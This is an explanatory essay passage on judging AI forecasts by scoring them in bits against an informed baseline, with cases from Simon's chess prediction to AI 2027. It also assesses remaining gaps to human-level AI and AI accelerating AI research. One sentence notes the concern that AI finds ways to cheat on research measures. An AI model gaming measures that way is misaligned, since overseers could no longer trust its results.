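Evans gives another example from 1990, when the research firm TeleGeography correctly expected people to have home computers that exchanged data across borders. It also expected the data exchange to increase the number of international telephone calls, because it was asking about new uses for the telephone network. Instead, the data went over the internet, and telephone calls eventually did too.

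A few people did imagine the platform. Evans's grandfather, the science-fiction writer Will Jenkins, published a story in 1946 about a worldwide network of computers that people used from terminals. Like the forecasters Wise studied, Jenkins was worse at predicting social change than technology. Evans writes that in the 1950s Jenkins could not imagine why his daughter wanted to work.

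## How much credit does a correct AI forecast deserve?

As with Kahn and Wiener's innovations, a correct forecast about AI deserves credit only if the forecaster gave the event a higher probability than the informed baseline, which is the probability that well-informed people of the time would have given it.

To measure the credit, take the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, divide it by the baseline probability, and take the logarithm to base 2:

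score in bits = log₂(forecaster's probability ÷ baseline probability).

A score of one bit means the forecaster gave the outcome twice the baseline probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 90% chance of arriving within five years, and it arrives. If informed contemporaries would have said 80%, the forecaster gains log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or 0.17 bits. If they would have said 10%, the gain is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 3.17 bits.

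If the invention doesn't arrive, we compare the forecaster's probability for that outcome with the baseline's. The forecaster gave it a 10% chance, and so loses 1 bit against the first baseline (20%) and 3.17 bits against the second (90%). A forecaster whose probability matches the baseline's scores zero whether or not the invention arrives.

Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's average score under this rule. If 80% is the right probability, a forecaster who says 90% gains 0.17 bits eight times in ten and loses 1 bit the other two times, an average loss of about 0.06 bits. If 90% is right, the forecaster gains an average of 0.05 bits against the 80% baseline and 2.54 bits against the 10% baseline. It would take about 48 forecasts against the 80% baseline to match the score of one against the 10% baseline.

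### Finding the baseline

The best baselines are probabilities that people wrote down before the outcome. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Market prices can also be baselines. If a contract that pays £1 when an event happens sells for 20p, traders think the chance is roughly 20%. A bet at even stakes shows only that one side thought the chance was above half and the other thought it was below.

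Older forecasts often express probabilities only in words. Fermi's "remote possibility" of a chain reaction meant about 10%, but a historian who did not know that might have guessed 1%. A forecaster who had given the chain reaction a 50% chance would score 2.3 bits against 10% and 5.6 bits against 1%.

Hindsight usually makes a reconstructed baseline too high, so the forecaster gets too little credit. Someone who had given the British victory in Fischhoff's experiment a 90% chance would score 1.4 bits against the 34% given by students who did not know the result, but only 0.7 bits against the 57% given by those who did. A forecaster's admirers can set the baseline too low by treating the most dismissive critic of the time as typical, for example by assuming that Newcomb spoke for everyone who knew about flying machines.

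### A chess champion within ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a lecture he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. The lecture, which they published the following year, contained four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Computers would also write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

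Simon supported these predictions with a list of working programs, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. One program had learned to tell two written characters apart. Another, by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, another machine designed small electric motors, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon claimed only that several computers could play chess at a rudimentary level. Chess play was therefore a demonstrated component, though computers were known not to play well yet.

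Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs, laughed at the prediction. He recalled in a tribute reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* that he had seen nothing like the play needed even at master level, and that Simon's program had never entered a tournament. But Berliner wrote the tribute after Simon died in 2001, when everyone knew the prediction had failed, and he got the year of the lecture wrong.

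The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print in 1958, but his criticism doesn't give a probability either. He thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining those words. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

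A bet gives better evidence of what experts expected, though it was made a year after the deadline. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet the AI researcher John McCarthy that no computer would beat him within ten years. So at least one leading researcher still thought ten years was enough for a computer to beat Levy, an easier opponent than the world champion. Levy won the bet in 1978 against a program running on a large mainframe, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts.

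The best programs of 1974 played just above 1600 on the American rating scale, according to Creative Computing (1984). Masters are rated at least 2200, and Bobby Fischer was rated 2780 when he retired. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1600 would score about one point in every 900 games against Fischer. Even in 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

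They gave no probabilities, so any score requires some guesses. If they were 90% confident of the ten-year deadline and informed contemporaries would have said 10%, they lost 3.17 bits. If contemporaries would have said 50%, they lost 2.3. If they had instead given a 95% chance that a computer would eventually become champion, at a time when experts were evenly divided, they would have gained 0.9 bits. On these assumptions, they deserve some credit for predicting that a computer would become champion, but lose more for the date.

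They were also partly wrong about how a computer would do it. They hoped to program the rules of thumb that people use, but Deep Blue relied mainly on examining up to 200 million positions a second. That required much faster machines. If computers double in speed every two years, they become 32 times faster in ten years and about a million times faster in forty.

The prediction about psychology came closer, but it was also late. Psychologists did not begin to accept in large numbers that thinking is computation until the late 1970s, when they got personal computers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that a Harvard research centre had run its computer for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, with 56 of those hours spent on debugging and maintenance. The prediction depended on psychologists having a computer they could easily use, a requirement Simon had not listed.

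In an email exchange a year after Deep Blue's victory, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Berliner remembered him arguing that such predictions push a field towards important goals. But if Simon meant the ten years partly as a goal, they were a poor guide to what would happen.

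### Results that expert panels thought unlikely

Simon and Newell were too optimistic about chess, but many forecasters of the early 2020s were too pessimistic about language models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally good records in earlier contests. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions, and the experts' lead over the superforecasters in bits.

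| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

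The experts gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, but they still scored better because the superforecasters gave them even lower chances. If no AI had reached the gold-medal standard, the experts would have scored only about 0.1 bits worse than the superforecasters on that question. The experts' leads on the four questions add up to 6 bits, but this total overstates the evidence because all four results depended on improvements in the same kind of AI system.

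Forecasters gave the olympiad result a probability of only a few per cent. It may now seem an obvious next step, because language models could already solve some competition problems by 2022, but the forecasters knew this or could easily have found it out. Anyone who had given the result an even chance would have scored 2.5 bits better than the experts and 4.4 bits better than the superforecasters.

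The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed.

A forecaster could look brilliant against one group of contemporaries and ordinary against another, so the choice of baseline matters. In contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself gave the best-calibrated forecasts, meaning their probabilities matched events most closely. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters'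 estimates were still too low. Combining forecasts usually gives a stronger baseline. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote what seemed most plausible for 2022, assumed it had happened, and then did the same for each later year.

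Kokotajlo later explained his method to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He forecast from components, starting with existing technology and asking what the obvious next step would be. The first component, OpenAI's GPT-3, was released in 2020 and could already predict text well. Further training could turn such a model into a chatbot. A chatbot could then write notes to itself while working on a problem, and several copies could check and call on one another. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble what developers now call agent frameworks.

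He was right about much of what the technology would do. He foresaw the 2023 excitement about chatbots. He predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, and he predicted useful AI assistants for 2026. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

Other dates were wrong. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years before the chip battle in his story. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. An AI did well in 2022 against people who did not know they were playing a machine. He also mentioned in passing that Kamala Harris was elected president, which did not happen.

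He was wrong about how assistants would develop, too. He thought developers would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He now thinks he should have worked out the costs, because processing a stream of images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

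Kokotajlo's biggest miss was about propaganda. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship had divided the internet by 2026 into ideological territories, each with its own software. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, though the effects of propaganda are hard to measure. Collier pointed out that many others who made bold predictions about AI in 2021 shared this fear. If informed people gave this outcome the same probability as Kokotajlo did, the mistake doesn't lower his score relative to the baseline, however prominent it was in his story.

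It is less clear how surprising his successes were. Collier thought that few people in 2021 were predicting such high revenues and training costs, and the panels' low expectations for AI tests suggest that informed people expected slower progress. But soon after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo noted that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had found his story "about right". If those readers were typical of informed people, he deserves less credit. However, the details in his story may have made the events seem more plausible to them, much as the invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's second group.

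Kokotajlo challenged anyone who used hindsight against him to produce an equally detailed forecast that they had written in 2021. This is a reasonable baseline, but few such forecasts exist. He wrote his for a workshop on stories of this kind, so grading every story from the workshop would be a fairer test.

Without such a comparison, the best-known success may partly reflect selection. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right" before listing several exceptions. Bold forecasters who were wrong are easier to forget. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. If informed people would have said 1%, his forecast scored 1.3 bits worse than theirs.

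Since Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, nobody can calculate his score exactly. Suppose he would have given working assistants by 2026 a 50% chance, and the baseline was 20%. That success is then worth 1.3 bits. His other successes would add less than they seem to, because most of them followed from one assumption, that language models would keep improving and people would pay for them.

### AI 2027 after its first year

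Kokotajlo used the same method with several co-authors in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In early 2026 he and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so the world covered about six months of the scenario in the roughly nine months to the end of 2025.

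The components behind the scenario's early predictions already worked in April 2025. Programs that could browse the web and write code were on sale, and the scenario predicted better ones. It predicted that personal assistants would struggle to gain widespread use and that coding agents would begin changing programmers' work. The forecasters judged both predictions correct. The scenario also described companies training models to follow a written specification of how they should behave. The forecasters noted that this was already true at publication and called it "an easy one". Such statements deserve almost no credit, because the baseline for something that has already happened is close to 100%.

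*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached only 74.5%. Forecasters in a survey of predictions for 2025 were also too optimistic. They expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. *AI 2027* did better than the survey on revenue. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion, whereas the survey's forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

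Some of the grades depended on which version of the forecast the graders used. One measure was the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI could complete 80% of the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress on this measure was at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and they put progress at 104% of the pace in a central version of the scenario's model without the error. Readers in April 2025 could see only the graph, so the lower figure is the fairer score for the published forecast, while the higher one is a better measure of the reasoning behind it.

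The estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research had a different problem. The authors had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, before the research organisation METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. One of the authors later explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that their low score on this measure was mostly due to the mistaken starting point, not slow progress afterwards. Forecasters need to know how good a component is now before predicting when it will be good enough.

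The overall figure also depended on how the graders combined the measures. Giving each category equal weight produced 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. The figure rose to 75% or 84% when each prediction had equal weight, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which had grown roughly as expected. The graders preferred the lower figures, which counts in their favour, but they were grading their own predictions. Independent graders might have given the predictions without numbers higher or lower scores.

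Progress at 65% of the predicted pace does not by itself show that the AI 2027 forecast was unreasonable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Someone who gives a median thinks there is an even chance that events will take longer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that other forecasters also expected too much of 2025. Compared with those forecasts, AI 2027 loses less credit for its pace than the 65% suggests.

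### Does a good short-term record make distant forecasts more credible?

Near-term results can help people choose between forecasters whose larger theories make different near-term predictions. Suppose this year's results had a 40% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under another. The results favour the first theory by a factor of four, or 2 bits. Someone who had given the first theory a one in five chance of being right, and the second four in five, should now think them equally likely. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on tests, so the results of those tests bear on their disagreement with people who expected it later.

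Collier saw the accuracy of the 2021 story as a reason to take *AI 2027* more seriously. Kokotajlo thought it should change her mind by an amount that was "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He added that over the past decade, people who dismissed advanced AI as science fiction had generally made worse predictions than those who expected it soon, though he named some who had been too optimistic.

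People can agree on how well AI will score on tests and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, who disagree about how well tests measure progress towards human-level AI. If both sides expected high scores, high scores do not show which of them is right about the more distant future.

A longer forecast may also need more things to go right. Kokotajlo described his 2021 story as a series of steps from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning in writing, and then to agents. *AI 2027* adds large groups of agents working together, systems that keep learning as they work, new designs, and AI that greatly speeds up its own development. If a skilled forecaster has an 80% chance of being right about each step, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance of getting four steps right is 41% and the chance of getting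 eight right is 17%. Even after getting the first four right, the forecaster would still have only a 41% chance of getting the last four right.

The 2022 tournament gave little support to the idea that short-term accuracy identifies the best long-term forecasters. Participants who did well on the 38 answered questions were no more likely than the others to hold any particular view about long-term risks, including those from AI, and the main groups differed little in accuracy. Anyone who wanted to follow the most accurate participants would therefore not have known which view to adopt. The results do not show that accurate participants are bad at long-term forecasts, because nobody yet knows which of those forecasts were right.

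A good short-term record can also come from assuming that little will change. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Someone who had applied the first rule to living standards would have been right for centuries and then missed the Industrial Revolution. Collier defended her caution with the same history, pointing out that people would have been correct to expect no such revolution at almost any moment in the past. Kokotajlo replied that economic growth has sped up over the long run, so the forecast depends on which trend one continues.

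His success in 2021 is therefore good evidence for forecasts that go one step beyond something that already works, but weaker evidence for forecasts that need several further steps. The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030, when researchers can check whether the most accurate forecasters after three years were also the most accurate after eight.

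## Are the components of human-level AI already in hand?

Kokotajlo's most successful predictions went one step beyond something that already worked, so it matters whether human-level AI is now one step away or several. In 1892, everything that Crookes listed as missing from wireless telegraphy was an improvement on something that already worked in a laboratory. If the remaining gaps in AI are like that, someone will probably close them, though perhaps much later than forecasters expect. If human-level AI is more like human hibernation in 1967, it depends on a central component that nobody has shown to work.

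Human-level AI is harder to judge than either, partly because people disagree about what it is. Here it means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Companies usually speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define in various ways. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that could do nearly all such work, but needed far more practice than a person to learn each job, would count as human-level AI here but would not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

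The components people list for human-level AI are mostly abilities, such as remembering, planning and learning from experience, whereas the components of a telephone were objects that an engineer could test on a bench. Abilities come in degrees, so two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it has one of them. One mechanism can also supply several abilities. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation. It also proved good at predicting text and generating images, so a mechanism that supplies one missing ability may supply others.

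AI can also help people build the missing components. Radio did little to help engineers invent the vacuum tube, but AI already writes much of the code that companies use to develop new AI systems.

### What might be missing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents the best-documented case that existing methods may be enough in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It reports that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but still falls short in judgement, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. But Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It says AI can now do much of that work, so even if AI never acquires good judgement, people could choose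 the directions and leave the rest to AI.

Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce this judgement. In one future it describes, progress stalls until someone finds a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. It considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a missing component might be something nobody measures. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is also optimistic about existing trends, and its model forecasts a fully automated coder by about 2030, with superintelligence soon after.

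Patel came to expect advanced AI much sooner, even though he still saw the same gaps in its abilities. In June 2025, he called continual learning a huge bottleneck in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the experience made him expect human-level AI later. By November 2026, he expected superintelligence by 2030, although he still thought that models lacked basic learning abilities and could not replace his video editor. He now expected AI that was good at AI research to close those gaps.

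Continual learning means continuing to learn after training. A language model's knowledge is stored in billions of numbers called weights, which developers set during training. Using the model does not normally change them, so what a user teaches it is lost unless other software saves notes. In April 2026, Hassabis listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, also named continual learning when he predicted in October 2025 that the work would take about a decade. He called himself "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, Fortune (2025) reported.

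A year later Karpathy wrote that a few professionals were seeing "the curve going vertical" while most saw only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. The progress he described was mainly in programming and mathematics and would not necessarily close the gaps he had named, although he sounds as if he expects faster progress than when he forecast a decade.

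Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. One obstacle to continual learning is that training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". His group's method regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that it can keep learning, and it has worked in small networks. Continual learning is therefore a demonstrated component by the same low standard that counts Hughes's signals around a house as one for radio. But Sutton, like Tesla with his earth currents, has a stake in his claim, because he has co-founded a company to build such systems. The method may also fail in large networks.

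Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models are the wrong starting point. He argues that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly 2 million bytes a second arriving through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

This is about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, and it contains much about the physical world that nobody writes down. LeCun wants machines to learn from video to predict the consequences of actions, and to use those predictions to plan. He also argues that errors build up when a model produces text one word at a time. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-word answer has only a 37% chance of staying right. However, models can now often detect and correct their own mistakes, which this calculation ignores.

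The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made reliability his main objection. He argues that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and he wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. The usual measures of progress do not settle his objection. METR, for example, reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at an 80% success rate, but accounting work requires a much higher rate than that.

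### Is computing power the deciding component?

Some forecasters have tried to avoid listing abilities by asking how much computing power human-level AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1998 by starting with the retina. He estimated that it detects edges or motion at a million points ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take

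1,000,000,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card that could do about 8 × 10¹³ calculations a second. These calculations are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, but his forecast was close. Nobody has written a program that makes such a card as capable as a person.

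Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but not what it would take to find the right program. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used several "biological anchors" to estimate the computing needed to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The lowest anchor was the computing a human brain does while growing up, about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ in all. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors during evolution. After weighing the anchors, she gave a median date of about 2050 for such an AI.

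GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times the lowest anchor, and it was not transformative in her sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training runs have grown four to five times larger each year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, getting from the lowest anchor to the highest would still take 26 years.

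Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that such methods never work. He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs, and that a new method could change the requirement at any time. Later progress partly supports him. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2 on one simple measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But that averages to a factor of about 2.5 a year, and Cotra had allowed for such gradual improvement. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for sudden changes, which no trend would reveal beforehand.

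Better algorithms cannot simply replace computing power either. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, so some ideas may help only on very large computers. Computing power is a necessary component, but the amount AI needs depends on what else people discover, just as the sensitivity Crookes needed in a receiver depended on whether engineers could aim the waves.

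### The rise and fall of a gap: ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure what AI still lacked. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The score depends partly on how many moves a player uses, so it is not the percentage of levels the model completed.

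In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30% in July, so the improvement came from more than one company. In its notes from the games, Astra used a shorthand it had made up to record the positions of objects, the rules and its plans.

Astra also scored 99.9%, and the difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI had objected to this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One of the two settings preserved the model's private reasoning between requests, and the other compressed long conversations so that the model could continue. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved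 all six levels with these settings.

ARC Prize now reports results with both the standard harness and the developer's own settings. It prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Results with the developer's settings show how well a model performs with the tools made for it. Astra was also cheaper to run with OpenAI's settings, costing about $19,000 for a score of 99.9%, compared with $26,000 for 62.7% with the standard harness. It still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

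Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. The programmer Willison noted at the launch that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Astra's closest competitor, had no published score.

The 62.7% figure is the right one for judging progress since March, but 99.9% matters more for judging whether a working system exists, because an invention may use any parts that work. Much of what looked like a missing ability in the model was an integration problem, because the model could not retain its earlier reasoning. A forecaster who had seen only the 0.50% figure might have expected the gap to last for many years.

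ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, even on games it could solve. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* quotes Chollet dismissing language models as a dead end for AGI. The article adds that no language model has come close on his tests, but Astra's result has made that claim out of date. Chollet's own remark is harder to judge because he made it in 2024, before developers trained models to reason at length. Whether he was wrong depends partly on whether Astra still counts as the kind of model he meant.

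Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement OpenAI published at the launch. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Developers could also practise on the public games, so familiarity with the format may explain some of the gain. And Astra learned each game by keeping notes and reasoning, without changing its weights, so the result does not show that AI has closed the gap in continual learning. Two months later, Patel still named how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as a key difference between them and AI. That was already out of date for small puzzle games, though he may have had richer games in mind.

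### Can AI research close the remaining gaps?

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks that estimate is also somewhat high.

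Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI. A skilled person can make the code run about four times as fast in four to eight hours. Claude made it run about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Claude agents also worked on the problem of how a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, and the agents closed 97%. But the agents used 800 working hours, about ten times as many as two people work in a week, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

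The evidence on judgement is much weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a project had equal numbers of good and bad choices, it would prefer the model's suggestion to the researcher's about 42% of the time. The model is therefore useful for catching mistakes but can't yet replace the researcher.

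According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows researchers' demand for AI, not how much they gain from it, and the starting share may have been tiny. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI also claims to see "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The term means AI that improves AI, which in its full form would design and build its own successor.

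Speeding up one part of research helps only as much as the other parts allow. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Anthropic has already found that people reviewing code have become a bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's contribution would keep speeding up progress without more researchers or computers. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about seven points, and that tripling it again would take about three times as much research effort. The process would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised effective research effort by about 15%, which would roughly triple it over seven points.

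Recent models fall short of that. The index rose 16 points between the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made research four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. If AI only doubled productivity, each point raised it by about 4%.

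Recent gains per point could be larger than this average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. But they note that research depends on computing for experiments as well as on people's work, so the effect on research as a whole is smaller than on people's output. The estimate is good evidence that AI already helps speed up AI research, but it is too rough to show when, or whether, the process will sustain itself.

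Even self-sustaining progress might leave some gaps open. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and writing efficient code, while improving slowly elsewhere. Some of those rapid gains are also limited. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cindy Wu argues that most of the work lies in turning a vague ability into something researchers can measure without AI finding ways to cheat. Patel replies that measures of general ability exist, such as how well a model predicts unfamiliar text. He is probably right for abilities that improve along with prediction, but even Anthropic's measure of research judgement depends on another copy of Claude to decide who chose better.

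### What the current dates refer to

Forecasts of human-level AI range from 2028 to the middle of the century, but they are not all about the same thing.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028–29 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without help | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
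| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a conversation test, a reading test and a mathematics exam and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that could do all the coding at an AI company | About 2030 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general" system that also passes a longer conversation test and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
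| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and helped write its essay, so his forecast and the essay are not independent. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he calls his belief that AI research will become fully automated "a reluctant view". His 60% forecast covers only AI research, and a system that could automate that research might still be unable to do many other jobs.

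The two Metaculus dates come from a similar crowd on the same site but are four years apart. The later one requires a robot's dexterity as well as intellectual work. The institute's dates apply only if human-level AI arrives before 2100, which its median expert gave an 80% chance. That makes the chance of human-level AI by 2050 roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The institute's demanding definition explains some of the difference from Hassabis, but probably not all of it. Patel expects something beyond human-level AI nearly twenty years before the institute's experts expect AI that meets their definition.

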